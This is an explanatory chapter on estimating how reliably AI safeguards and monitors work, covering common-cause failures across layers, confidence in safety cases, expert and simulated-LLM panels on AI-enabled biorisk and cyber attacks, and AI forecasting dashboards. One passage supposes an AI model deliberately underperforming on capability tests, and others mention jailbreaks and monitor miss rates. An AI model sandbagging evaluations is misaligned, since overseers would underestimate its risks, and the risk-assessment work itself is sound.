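In the chapter's example, P_A and P_B are both one in 1,000. Britain's nuclear industry doesn't accept claims that common-cause faults are rarer than one in 100,000 per operating hour, so the example uses that figure for C. The total is 1.1 in 100,000, and about 91% of it comes from the common cause. An AI developer could adopt a similar minimum. It would be arbitrary, but it would stop anyone from reaching a tiny figure just by adding layers and multiplying their failure probabilities.

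If experts struggle to put a number on "a shared weakness", the analyst can ask about something specific that would affect every layer. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the agent is much more capable than expected. Each layer then misses 30% of attempts, and otherwise it misses 5%. Each layer's average is still 10%, but the probability that all three fail is

0.2 × 0.3³ + 0.8 × 0.05³ = 0.0055

This is 0.55%, over five times the figure for independent layers, even though the layers are independent once we know how capable the agent is. A Bayesian network extends this calculation to many linked events. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) say that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events. They recommend Bayesian networks for AI, along with copulas, which are formulas that join separate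 distributions with a chosen strength of dependence.

### Seven parts of a safety case

Safety cases have the same difficulty, because a structured argument can't be stronger than the claims it combines. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a small part of a published template for arguing that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyber misuse. The claim in that part is that the developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days.

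The main claim rests on three smaller claims. The first is that monitoring would detect the attack within a day, the second is that staff would revise the safety case within five days, and the third is that they would take the system offline within one more day. Each smaller claim depends on some evidence and on an assumption that the evidence is good enough, which makes six components. The seventh is the assumption that the three claims together are sufficient.

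Barrett and colleagues combined the components in two ways. The "product" method multiplies the confidence in each and assumes independence. The "sum of doubts" method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1. For seven components with the same confidence p, the formulas are

Product: confidence in the whole = p⁷

Sum of doubts: confidence in the whole ≥ 1 − 7(1 − p)

To reach 95% confidence in the whole, both methods require about 99.3% confidence in each component. If a full safety case had 70 components, each would need about 99.93%. When Barrett and colleagues used illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% for the three smaller claims, the product method gave 20%. The sum-of-doubts method gave a result below zero, which they rounded up to zero.

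They describe both methods as assuming independence, but the sum of doubts doesn't need it. However the components are related, the chance that at least one is wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances of being wrong, and it equals that sum if no two can be wrong together. A manager who doesn't know how the components are linked can therefore subtract the sum from one to get a cautious lower limit on the chance that all of them are right.

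A chain of claims is more likely to hold if errors in the claims tend to coincide, because the chain fails if any one claim is wrong. Seven claims that each have a 95% chance of being true have a 70% chance of all being true if they are independent, and a 95% chance if they are always true or false together. For safeguard layers, coinciding failures are the worst case, because the safeguards fail only if every layer does.

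Both methods also produce a lower confidence figure when an author spells out a hidden assumption, because doing so adds a component, even though it makes the argument clearer. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, whose method Barrett and colleagues used, suggest adjusting the figure upwards in such cases, but the size of the adjustment is a matter of opinion. They advise caution with the absolute figures and recommend using them mainly for less critical systems.

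Barrett and colleagues suggest that diverse arguments for the same claim could make the target easier to reach. If two independent arguments each have a 90% chance of being sound, there is a 99% chance that at least one is. Each of the seven components could reach 99.3% with two independent arguments that each have about a 91.5% chance of being sound. But if there is even a 1% chance that a shared flaw undermines both arguments for a component, confidence in that component can't exceed 99%. If this is true of all seven, the product method gives at most about 93% for the whole. The arguments therefore need different evidence and reasoning as well as different authors.

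### When the argument itself is wrong

A small probability at the end of a tree depends on the tree being right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a general formula for this kind of doubt, which the example of the newly certified airliners has already illustrated. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. A safety report gives P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, but a decision maker needs P(X):

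P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a developer's argument gives a one in a million chance of a catastrophe. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 1%. The formula gives

0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

The corrected figure is 11 in a million, eleven times the original estimate, and ten of the 11 come from the possibility of a flaw in the argument. If a stronger argument gave one in a billion, with the same chance of a flaw, the corrected figure would still be about ten in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same criticism of claims about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. One physicist put the probability that it would create a disastrous black hole below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far smaller than the chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind that figure.

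To judge whether 1 in 1,000 is a fair allowance for a flaw, Ord and colleagues looked at how often journals retract papers. One study of biomedical research estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Not every retraction is due to an honest error, but many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues also suggest considering the theory, the model and the calculations separately. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers understood the theory but left one reaction out of their model, so they predicted a yield of four to eight megatons when the actual yield was 15.

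Long arguments have more chances for mistakes. A safety analysis for an American particle collider put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year, in an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong.

That analysis did contain a flaw, which nobody noticed until the collider had been running for five years. But other researchers corrected it and put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. Most flaws in an argument don't mean the danger is large, so the formula's result depends heavily on P(X|not A). The table uses the same one-in-a-million estimate and 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw.

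| Risk if the argument is flawed | Corrected risk | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 101 times |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 11 times |
| 0.01% | 1 in 910,000 | 1.1 times |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | unchanged |

Ord and colleagues admit that this is usually the hardest number to estimate. Someone who wants a higher or lower total can get it by changing this number, so the 1% in the example needs its own justification. An analyst can ask the experts which flaws they consider most likely and have them estimate the risk if each one is present. For a safeguard, one flaw might be a weakness shared by the layers, and another might be an arithmetic error that barely changes the answer.

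A very small estimate has much more room to be too low than too high, so a flaw is more reason to raise it than to lower it. This is also why random errors push small estimates up. For an estimate near 50%, a flaw could just as well mean that the risk is lower.

No argument is certain, so the correction will always leave some risk, but a second argument can reduce it. If the second argument also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and is independent of the first, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, and the corrected risk falls from 11 in a million to about 1.01 in a million. If one in ten of the first argument's flaws would also invalidate the second, the corrected risk is about 2 in a million.

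Critics also say that the correction would forbid almost anything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism links the two, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster and the risks cancel out. That reply doesn't cover every far-fetched threat. In a related objection, "Pascal's mugging", a sufficiently terrible outcome seems to justify any precaution, however unlikely the outcome is. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that this objection is irrelevant to AI because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. But a developer's safety argument may claim a very small probability, and then the size of the correction matters a great deal.

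The correction applies to Ord and colleagues' own argument too. In their main example, the correction raises an estimate from one in a billion to about one in a million. Even someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong should estimate about one in ten million, still a hundred times the original figure.

A more likely mistake is to count the same doubt twice. If the experts have included a 2% chance of an unknown shared weakness, the analyst shouldn't add a further allowance for the layers not being independent. She should reserve the correction for flaws the tree doesn't account for, such as a missing cause, a misread test record or an error in the calculations.

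## What have expert panels said about AI safeguards?

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how much language models might raise the risk of an epidemic. More than three-quarters of the experts had a doctorate, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work. Participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, first without conditions and then under a series of scenarios. The table shows some of the experts' median answers from *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*.

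| Scenario | Median expert |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with two safeguards in place | 0.4% |

Under the first safeguard, developers would both keep the weights of their leading models private, so that outsiders couldn't run or alter the models themselves, and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its restrictions. The second safeguard would legally require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their customers and orders.

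The institute didn't test any safeguards, so the answers are opinions about what the safeguards would do, but they are at least about a defined event. An earlier survey, in 2024, asked 76 experts how effective they thought 27 measures for reducing AI risks would be, but "effective", like "probably works", can mean very different probabilities to different people.

### What the two medians can't show

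In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the median estimate, and the safeguards remove 0.85 of them. It is tempting to conclude that the experts expected the safeguards to prevent about nine-tenths of the added harm. But the expert with the median answer to one question may not be the expert with the median answer to the next. Three hypothetical experts could produce the same medians:

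| | Risk without safeguards | Risk with safeguards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 20% |
| Expert 2 | 1.25% | 1.2% | 4% |
| Expert 3 | 5% | 0.1% | 98% |
| Median | 1.25% | 0.4% | 20% |

The median risk falls by 68%, although two of the three experts think the safeguards would do little. To find out how much a panel expects a safeguard to reduce risk, an analyst has to calculate the reduction each expert expects and then take the median.

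The experts also judged the safeguards as a package. Suppose they did expect about a tenth of the added risk to remain, and that this equals the chance that an attempt gets past both safeguards. If the two work independently, each might miss about 32% of attempts, or one might miss 10% and the other might stop nothing. A developer deciding which safeguard to improve would need to know how much each one misses.

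A reduction in risk also differs from a miss probability, because a safeguard can lower risk by deterring people without catching anyone. Screening DNA orders would also stop some people who had no help from AI, which would remove part of the 0.3% baseline risk. The miss probability of either safeguard could therefore be higher than a tenth even if the experts were exactly right about the risk.

Disagreement about the level of risk is much larger than the effect attributed to the safeguards. When the institute later put a nearly identical question to 77 forecasters in connection with the Active Site trial, the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 200. The safeguards lowered the median by a factor of three. People who disagree about the level of risk could still agree on the proportion that a safeguard removes, but checking this would require their individual answers.

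### Scenarios that arrived early

Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched those virologists in April 2025. AI could probably also give strong answers to long questions about biological threats, a second capability from the scenarios.

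If the experts' conditional estimates were right, the risk for 2028 should then have been about 1.5%. But the 77 forecasters, whom the institute surveyed after o3's result, gave a median of 0.3%. Their question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should have made their answer slightly higher, if anything.

There are several possible explanations. The two panels consisted of different people. The later one may have assumed that developers' existing safeguards would hold, which would fit the 0.4% in the first study. Or people may react more strongly to a danger described in a scenario than to the same danger when it appears in a test result. If so, conditional forecasts exaggerate how much a new capability, and perhaps a safeguard, will change people's minds. The panels did give similar forecasts for one hypothetical result. When Parry and colleagues asked the later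 panel to suppose that half the novices in a repeat of the laboratory trial succeeded, the median was 1.3%, almost the same as in the influenza scenario.

The easiest way to choose between these explanations would be to ask the original 68 participants the unconditional question again. If they still said 0.3% after learning that the condition had been met, a manager would have good reason to distrust their other conditional answers, including the one about safeguards.

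### From a benchmark score to a probability

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, took a more detailed approach to cyber attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from simple email fraud to espionage by states. Each model estimates yearly damage by multiplying four factors:

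number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

As a made-up example, suppose that without AI, 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $500,000 of damage per success. The expected damage is $25 million a year. If AI raises these figures to 120 groups, 15 attempts, 8% and $600,000, the expected damage rises to about $86 million a year, about three and a half times as much, although no single factor doubles.

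The figures without AI come from historical data, and a specialist reviewed each model. To test whether such reviews catch errors, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This is reassuring about large errors, but a reviewer can recognise a wrong figure without being able to supply a very accurate one.

For the figures with AI, the experts needed some description of how capable the AI was. SaferAI used tasks from two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench of 40 real software flaws. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark. They then asked, in effect:

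> If this is the hardest task that an AI model can solve, and the attackers have full access to that model, what is the value of this factor?

A model counts as able to solve a task if it succeeds more than nine times in ten. The experts were supposed to infer from the task what else such a model could do. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes an earlier exercise of this kind, in which experts judged the chance that attackers would succeed in developing malicious software with AI, given that it was 25% without AI. Suppose an expert says 35% for a model that can only just solve the second task and 45% for one that can only just solve the third, which gives two points on a curve. An analyst who later tests a new model and finds its limit halfway between the two tasks can read 40% off the curve without consulting the experts again.

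Nine experts answered such questions for one of the nine models, ransomware attacks on small companies. They followed the IDEA protocol, with superforecasters leading the online discussion between the two rounds. Because there were ten factors and five levels of capability, each expert had to answer up to 50 of the protocol's four-step questions per round and give reasons for each answer. To reduce the load, the researchers left out attack steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time.

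A computer combines the answers by picking an expert at random, drawing a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplying the values, and repeating this many times. This amounts to averaging the experts' whole distributions. It also keeps each expert's answers together, which matters if someone who expects more attackers also expects them to succeed more often.

In seven of the nine models, the best AI available in autumn 2025 raised the expected damage. But human experts gave estimates for only the ransomware model, and language models acting as experts gave them for the other eight. Murray and colleagues describe the results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

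None of these numbers accounts for safeguards on the AI model, because the experts had to assume that attackers have full access, either by getting past the safeguards or by using a model without any. An analyst can still use the results to work out how effective safeguards would have to be. In the made-up example, AI adds about $61 million of damage a year. If the developer is willing to tolerate $6 million of that, its safeguards have to prevent about 90% of the added damage. SaferAI's experts didn't assess whether safeguards can do this.

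### What SaferAI found difficult

SaferAI's first problem was finding experts. It approached 43 people, and nine accepted. Few people know both AI and the relevant kind of attack well, and a single model can take up to a month of part-time work.

Their answers also included apparent mistakes. One expert's estimate for a factor with AI was a third of the figure without it, which would mean that AI made the attackers much worse off. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of capability. Both may have had reasons, but the first expert more likely overlooked the figure without AI. The experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues note that this may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a quantity has no such limit.

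The researchers had no known answers to score the experts against, so they checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average. An expert who disagrees with eight equally informed colleagues should probably be less certain. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. This check is a poor substitute for seed questions because, as the researchers acknowledge, the whole group might be far from the truth. If it is, an expert who has good evidence against the others, and rightly gives a narrow range, gets one of the worst scores.

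The model leaves out some links between the factors. For example, more people will probably attempt an attack if it is more likely to succeed. Suppose it is equally likely that 50 groups each attack once with a 2% chance of success or that 150 groups each attack once with a 10% chance. The expected number of successes is eight, but multiplying the average number of groups by the average chance of success gives six.

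Two other gaps make the total too low. The experts' ranges describe their uncertainty about the average attack, so they hardly cover the rare attack that does enormous damage. Every estimate also depends on the benchmark score. If testers fail to bring out everything an AI model can do, or the model deliberately performs badly, the scores will be too low. This is a common-cause failure in the risk assessment, because it makes the estimates in all nine risk models too low. Murray and colleagues say that uncertainty about the scores would outweigh every other factor if it were included in the calculation.

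### Two policies for computer worms

The survey that comes closest to comparing safeguards is a small pilot by the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Forecasting Research Institute, described in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026). In July and August 2025, eight cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters answered questions about worms (malicious programs that spread between computers by themselves), particularly worms that destroy data.

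Respondents had to imagine that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to build a rare and powerful kind of attack tool with three months of work. The median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41% if developers released such AI openly and without safeguards, and the median superforecaster put it at 15%. Both figures were at least three times the same group's estimate without the new capability.

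Respondents then judged two alternative policies. Under one, developers would keep the models private and add safeguards against misuse. Under the other, selected defenders would get the models four months before everyone else. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought either policy would lower the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much, and some expected little effect. They thought safeguards would mainly hold back less skilled attackers. Several doubted that four months would be long enough for defenders.

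The groups roughly agreed on the size of the risk but, judging by their reasoning, not on which attackers it came from. That disagreement affects estimates of how much a safeguard helps. Suppose a safeguard stops 90% of unskilled attackers and no skilled ones. It removes 72% of the risk if unskilled attackers account for 80% of it, but only 18% if they account for 20%. Two experts could therefore agree on the total risk and on the safeguard's miss probability for each kind of attacker, yet differ by a factor of four about its value.

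The survey also shows how small probabilities can distort an estimate. Respondents gave probabilities for several ranges of total yearly damage, and Halstead and Righetti used these to calculate an expected loss. Without any new AI capability, the expected loss was about $15 billion a year for the median expert and $10 billion for the median superforecaster, after respondents had a chance to adjust it. Based on history, the figure would be about $1 billion, and Halstead and Righetti consider the higher figures implausible.

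Much of the excess could come from the top of the scale. The median expert put the chance of losses between $1 trillion and $10 trillion at 0.095%. If a typical loss in that range is $3 trillion, this adds nearly $3 billion a year to the expected loss, almost three times the historical figure for all such worms. An expert who meant "practically impossible" and wrote 0.1% would have produced the same result. The survey's estimates of how much AI multiplies the risk are less exposed to this error, because it affects the figures both with and without AI.

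Halstead and Righetti acknowledge other weaknesses in the pilot. They recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report. Respondents had no chance to discuss their answers, and nobody can score most of the answers because the scenarios were hypothetical. Only four experts took part in a second round of questions that winter.

As with the virology test, the respondents probably expected the capability too late. The median expert thought AI would reach the scenario's level in 2031, and the median superforecaster said 2029. Halstead and Righetti say both dates now look conservative, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos model brought a dramatic improvement in such skills in 2026. They don't think their threshold has been met, since no version without strong safeguards had been released, but they find it hard to rule out that such a version would meet it.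 Whether the scenario has arrived may therefore depend on how well Anthropic's safeguards work.

### What nobody has asked

All these panels weighted the experts equally, either by taking medians or by drawing on each expert equally often. The superforecasters were chosen for their accurate forecasts, but those were mostly about geopolitics. The specialists, who presumably know most about the safeguards, had no comparable record. The evidence that both groups were too slow to expect new capabilities is a reason to score people's accuracy on this subject in particular. Even a panel as large as the 272 experts in a 2026 Delphi study would need scoring, because adding people reduces only the errors that differ from person to person, and most people on the virology panel were wrong in the same direction.

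Some seed questions could come from the risk models. One SaferAI model predicts that ransomware groups of a certain skill level will attack considerably more often once AI can solve every task in BountyBench. Murray and colleagues think the increase would be large enough for security companies to notice. They also want to publish predictions of controlled trials in advance, because outside such trials AI and the number of attacks change at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much one caused the other. Both kinds of prediction would test judgements about attackers, so safeguards would need their own seed questions, such as the pairs of results from before and after release.

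The other omission is the miss probability of a single safeguard layer. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports on the Forecasting Research Institute's regular AI panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%. Each forecast includes an assumption about safeguards, but readers can't recover that assumption from the number. Someone who expects very dangerous AI and good safeguards may give the same figure as someone who expects mildly dangerous AI and poor safeguards. The published highlights include a question about whether a government will restrict a model's release, but none about how well any safeguard works.

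The institute would have learned more with a small change to its 2025 questions. It could have asked experts for the risk with neither safeguard, with the first alone, with the second alone and with both. If the median expert's answers were 1.25%, 0.5%, 1.2% and 0.4%, in that order, the first safeguard would account for nearly all of the reduction in risk. The institute could also have asked how many of 1,000 people who try to get dangerous help from the model would succeed despite its safeguards. An expert may be much better able to answer that than to estimate the yearly risk of an epidemic, and testers can check at least part of the answer.

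Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe similarly doubted whether evaluation results are a good guide to real-world risk. A panel could address this doubt by estimating a safeguard layer's miss probability twice, once for staged attempts and once for real ones, and explaining the difference. But every extra layer, condition and level of capability multiplies the number of questions. Three layers that can each be present or absent make eight combinations, which at five levels of capability require 40 estimates for a single kind of harm. SaferAI's nine experts already did nearly as much work as busy specialists will do.

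## Can AI models replace the expert panel?

Human panels are too slow and expensive for most questions a developer would like to ask, as SaferAI's difficulties show. According to *Scalable Delphi*, a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, and a 1990 assessment of five American nuclear plants needed several hundred experts over several years. A language model can answer the same questions in minutes, without fatigue. It can also answer thousands of seed questions, and an analyst can repeat the whole exercise whenever the monitor or agent changes.

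### How a simulated panel works

Barrett and colleagues built an early version in February 2025 to estimate how serious various doubts about a safety case were. They ran 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave each copy one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy answered with a probability. If the standard deviation of the answers was 10 percentage points or more, the copies received a summary of all the answers and tried again, for up to five rounds. The final figure was a weighted average, with more weight given to the copies whose answers varied least between rounds. This weighting is questionable, because a copy that ignores a good argument gets more weight than one that responds to it.

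They tried the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters on Metaculus because its probabilities were less extreme. But cautious forecasts can be well calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

The panel then assigned probabilities of 62% to 73% to seven doubts about a safety case for cyber misuse, and 19% to an eighth. When Barrett and colleagues ran the procedure ten times, the standard deviation for each doubt was 4 to 7 percentage points. The answers were fairly stable, but this doesn't show that they were accurate, because a model that gets a question wrong will probably get it wrong every time.

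The panels in *Scalable Delphi* (February 2026) have only five members, all copies of one model. For questions about cyber attacks, their roles include malware analyst and compliance officer. Each panelist gives an estimate and explains it. Another copy of the model acts as mediator and summarises the arguments for higher and lower values without revealing who made them. The panelists then revise their estimates, and the panel's final estimate is the mean or median of these.

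### Tests against known answers

*Scalable Delphi* used three cybersecurity benchmarks with published success rates for AI agents. It hid one result at a time and had a panel estimate that result from the others and from descriptions of the agents. The panelists answered once, without discussion, so these tests can't show whether the mediator helps.

Panels using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, depending on the model and benchmark. Guessing the average of the other agents gave errors of 12.3 to 20.0 points. The correlation between estimates and true rates was 0.91 to 0.98. When the estimates were sorted into ten groups to measure calibration, the average estimate in each group typically differed from the average result by 1.6 to 4.1 points.

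The models' estimates did not come from memory alone. On the one benchmark whose early results might have been in their training data, GPT-5.1's average error rose from 4.5 to 18.9 points when it had to recall the rates without evidence. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the estimates became nearly useless.

The panelists' ranges were much worse than their best guesses. The ranges they called plausible contained the true rate only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

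These results are encouraging for quantities such as a 40% success rate, but an average error of five percentage points makes an estimate useless if the monitor's true miss probability is 0.1%. The calibration measure wouldn't detect this problem, because the lowest of its ten groups covers 0% to 10%. A panel that always said 1% when the truth was 0.001% would have a calibration error of about one percentage point, lower than that of any model in the study. To find out whether models can judge a monitor, an analyst would have to ask them to estimate the miss rates of several monitors without showing them the miss counts, then measure the errors in powers of ten.

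### Agreement with human panels

The researchers also repeated three studies of human experts. In the earlier exercise on malicious software, the estimates of two human panels differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1's panel differed from the first human panel by 5.0 points on average, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8. But a model whose estimates are close to one human panel's must differ from the other's, and nobody knows which panel was right.

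In SaferAI's ransomware study, the models' probabilities were close to the human experts', but some of their estimated counts were not. The experts started from ten groups of attackers without AI. For the most capable AI, the median estimate was 30 groups from the human experts, 27 from GPT-5.1 and 175 from Opus 4.1. Both models mentioned similar limits on growth, such as law enforcement, so their stated reasons don't explain why their answers differed more than sixfold. In the third study, on melting ice sheets, both models predicted about half as much sea-level rise as the human experts did for 2050 under strong warming.

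Discussion can make a simulated panel worse, as one question in the ransomware study shows. The researchers wrote in the instructions that victims pay 30% of the time and that the average payment is $550,000, then asked for the average ransom. They wanted the amount paid when a victim does pay, and the human experts understood this. But in each model's panel, four of the five panelists started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000.

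In the Opus 4.1 panel, the one panelist that had read the question as intended first answered $575,000. It cut its estimate to $275,000 after the mediator's summary showed that the others were far lower. The panelists never mentioned the multiplication in their written reasons. The researchers found it only in the reasoning traces, the working that a model produces before its answer. After they reworded the question, every panelist's first estimate for the least capable AI was within 6% of $550,000.

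Repeating a human study to fix one question would take weeks. Each of these simulated studies took less than half an hour and cost between $2 and $76. An analyst could therefore use a simulated panel to find ambiguities in the question about the monitor before any human expert sees it, even if she ignores the panel's estimates.

Giving copies of the same model different roles added little diversity. In the first round of the ransomware study, answers differed by an average of 2.4 points between roles on the same model and 4.8 points between models given the same role. After mediation, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Five copies that agree after discussion are therefore closer to one expert than to five, and their final spread is a poor measure of how uncertain the answer is.

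### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing AI models' forecasts of catastrophe on a public dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook. According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the dashboard uses the four models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, with no more than one model from each family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Each model searches the web every week and submits probabilities with a short rationale, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The headline figure is the unweighted median of their forecasts.

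The main question is whether AI will cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The models' median for the first 12 months was 0.01%. The table compares their later figures with answers from the institute's human experts to a similar question in May and June 2026.

| Catastrophe caused by AI | Median of four models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
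| By the end of 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By the end of 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The models' median estimate for 2050 is three times the experts', but the models differ by even more among themselves, from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Because the median is 6%, the other two models' estimates must average 6%, and neither can be below 4.5%. Opus 5 is therefore the outlier, and also the model closest to the human experts. Using the mean instead of the median would lower the models' figure only to about 5.3%. The choice of models matters more, since a dashboard that used only Opus 5 would show a lower risk than the experts gave.

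Researchers can also check the figures for different dates against one another. If the risk is 0.01% in the first 12 months and 0.47% by the end of 2030, about 0.46% is left for the remaining 3.3 years, or about 0.14% a year. That is 14 times the risk in the first year. The models may be predicting that AI will become much more dangerous after 2027, or 0.01% may just stand for "practically impossible". Asking the models for each year's risk separately, and for the reasons behind any jump, would help to tell these explanations apart.

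Nobody can score the forecasts for 2050 and 2100 for decades. The 2030 forecasts can be scored much sooner, but both panels consider a catastrophe by then so unlikely that if none happens, it will be little evidence that one panel forecasts better than the other. The institute argues for taking the models seriously based on their record on other forecasting questions.

### What the models' record shows

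The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about future events. Its questions come from regularly updated data, such as share prices, and from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. These are not the four models on the risk dashboard. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), an essay that draws on conversations with the institute's staff, estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised systems.

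Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputed the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people working largely alone. It also pointed out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Dominus (2026) tested all the ForecastBench entrants with enough results, including the superforecasters. After allowing for the number of tests, none had beaten the market prices they were given.

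Alexander reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, both in a Metaculus competition and on ForecastBench. But the objection that models may be copying market prices matters for the monitor, because no market exists for its miss probability.

A forecaster who does very well on ordinary questions may still be poor at judging very small probabilities, because the usual scores hardly register mistakes about them. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reports that GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 (lower is better) in an earlier round of ForecastBench. Forecasting 1% when the true chance is 0.01% adds only about 0.0001 to the score per question, so a model could make this mistake on every such question and keep its place on the leaderboard.

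Distinguishing a correct forecast of 0.01% from one of 0.1% would take about 4,500 independent questions, by the same calculation as for the seed questions. Models can answer that many, though no human panel would. But the analyst would have trouble finding 4,500 unrelated events that are that improbable and whose outcomes she can check.

The models that do best on ordinary questions can be the worst at judging extremes. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave about 30 models the weekly measles cases from the start of 1,339 outbreaks in American states and territories between 1928 and 1962, then asked for quantiles of later case counts. Models with higher scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index were more accurate two weeks ahead (a correlation of 0.64) but less accurate 20 weeks ahead (−0.41). The more capable models projected the early growth further, so their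 90% quantiles were far too high when an outbreak faded.

A yes-or-no score didn't show this reversal. In a similar test based on a strategy game, Merrill and colleagues found that more capable models did worse when scored on their full set of quantiles but better on yes-or-no questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions. The institute planned to add quantile questions in autumn 2026.

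Subject knowledge didn't always improve the models' forecasts. In one test, a model's output on Brazilian prices during the hyperinflation of the 1980s mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise them, but its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

This is a reason to be cautious about the risk dashboard, which selects its models by the same index. A forecast of AI risk in 2050 depends on how far AI's rapid progress will continue, and the most capable models may extrapolate it too far. But the dashboard's models are newer, can search the web and answer a different kind of question. Alexander also says that human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, for example, the best of them gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. The models' 6% could therefore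 be too high or too low, and their success on ForecastBench doesn't show which.

### Which objections can be tested?

Models learn from much of the same text, so they are likely to share mistakes. The risk dashboard is particularly exposed to this because two of its four models come from OpenAI and the other two from Anthropic. If every pair of panelists has the same correlation r between their errors, a panel of n is worth

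n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent panelists. With a correlation of 0.8, 50 copies are worth 1.24 panelists, and no number of copies is worth more than 1.25. Human experts share mistakes too, as two of the three specialists in the motor neurone disease study did. An analyst can measure the correlation for both kinds of panel by giving them the same seed questions. She would need recent or unpublished answers, because a model may have seen older ones in training or be able to find them online.

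The ransom question showed that wording affects models, but it isn't known whether a different response scale would change their estimates of extinction as much as it changed the public's. This is easy to test because a model has no memory of its previous answers in a new conversation. An analyst could ask for the monitor's miss probability as a percentage, as "1 in X" and as a count out of a million, with different reference events each time. She shouldn't use any of the answers if they differ by a factor of 1,000. If they agree, the model has avoided an inconsistency that is common in people, though its answers could still all be wrong.

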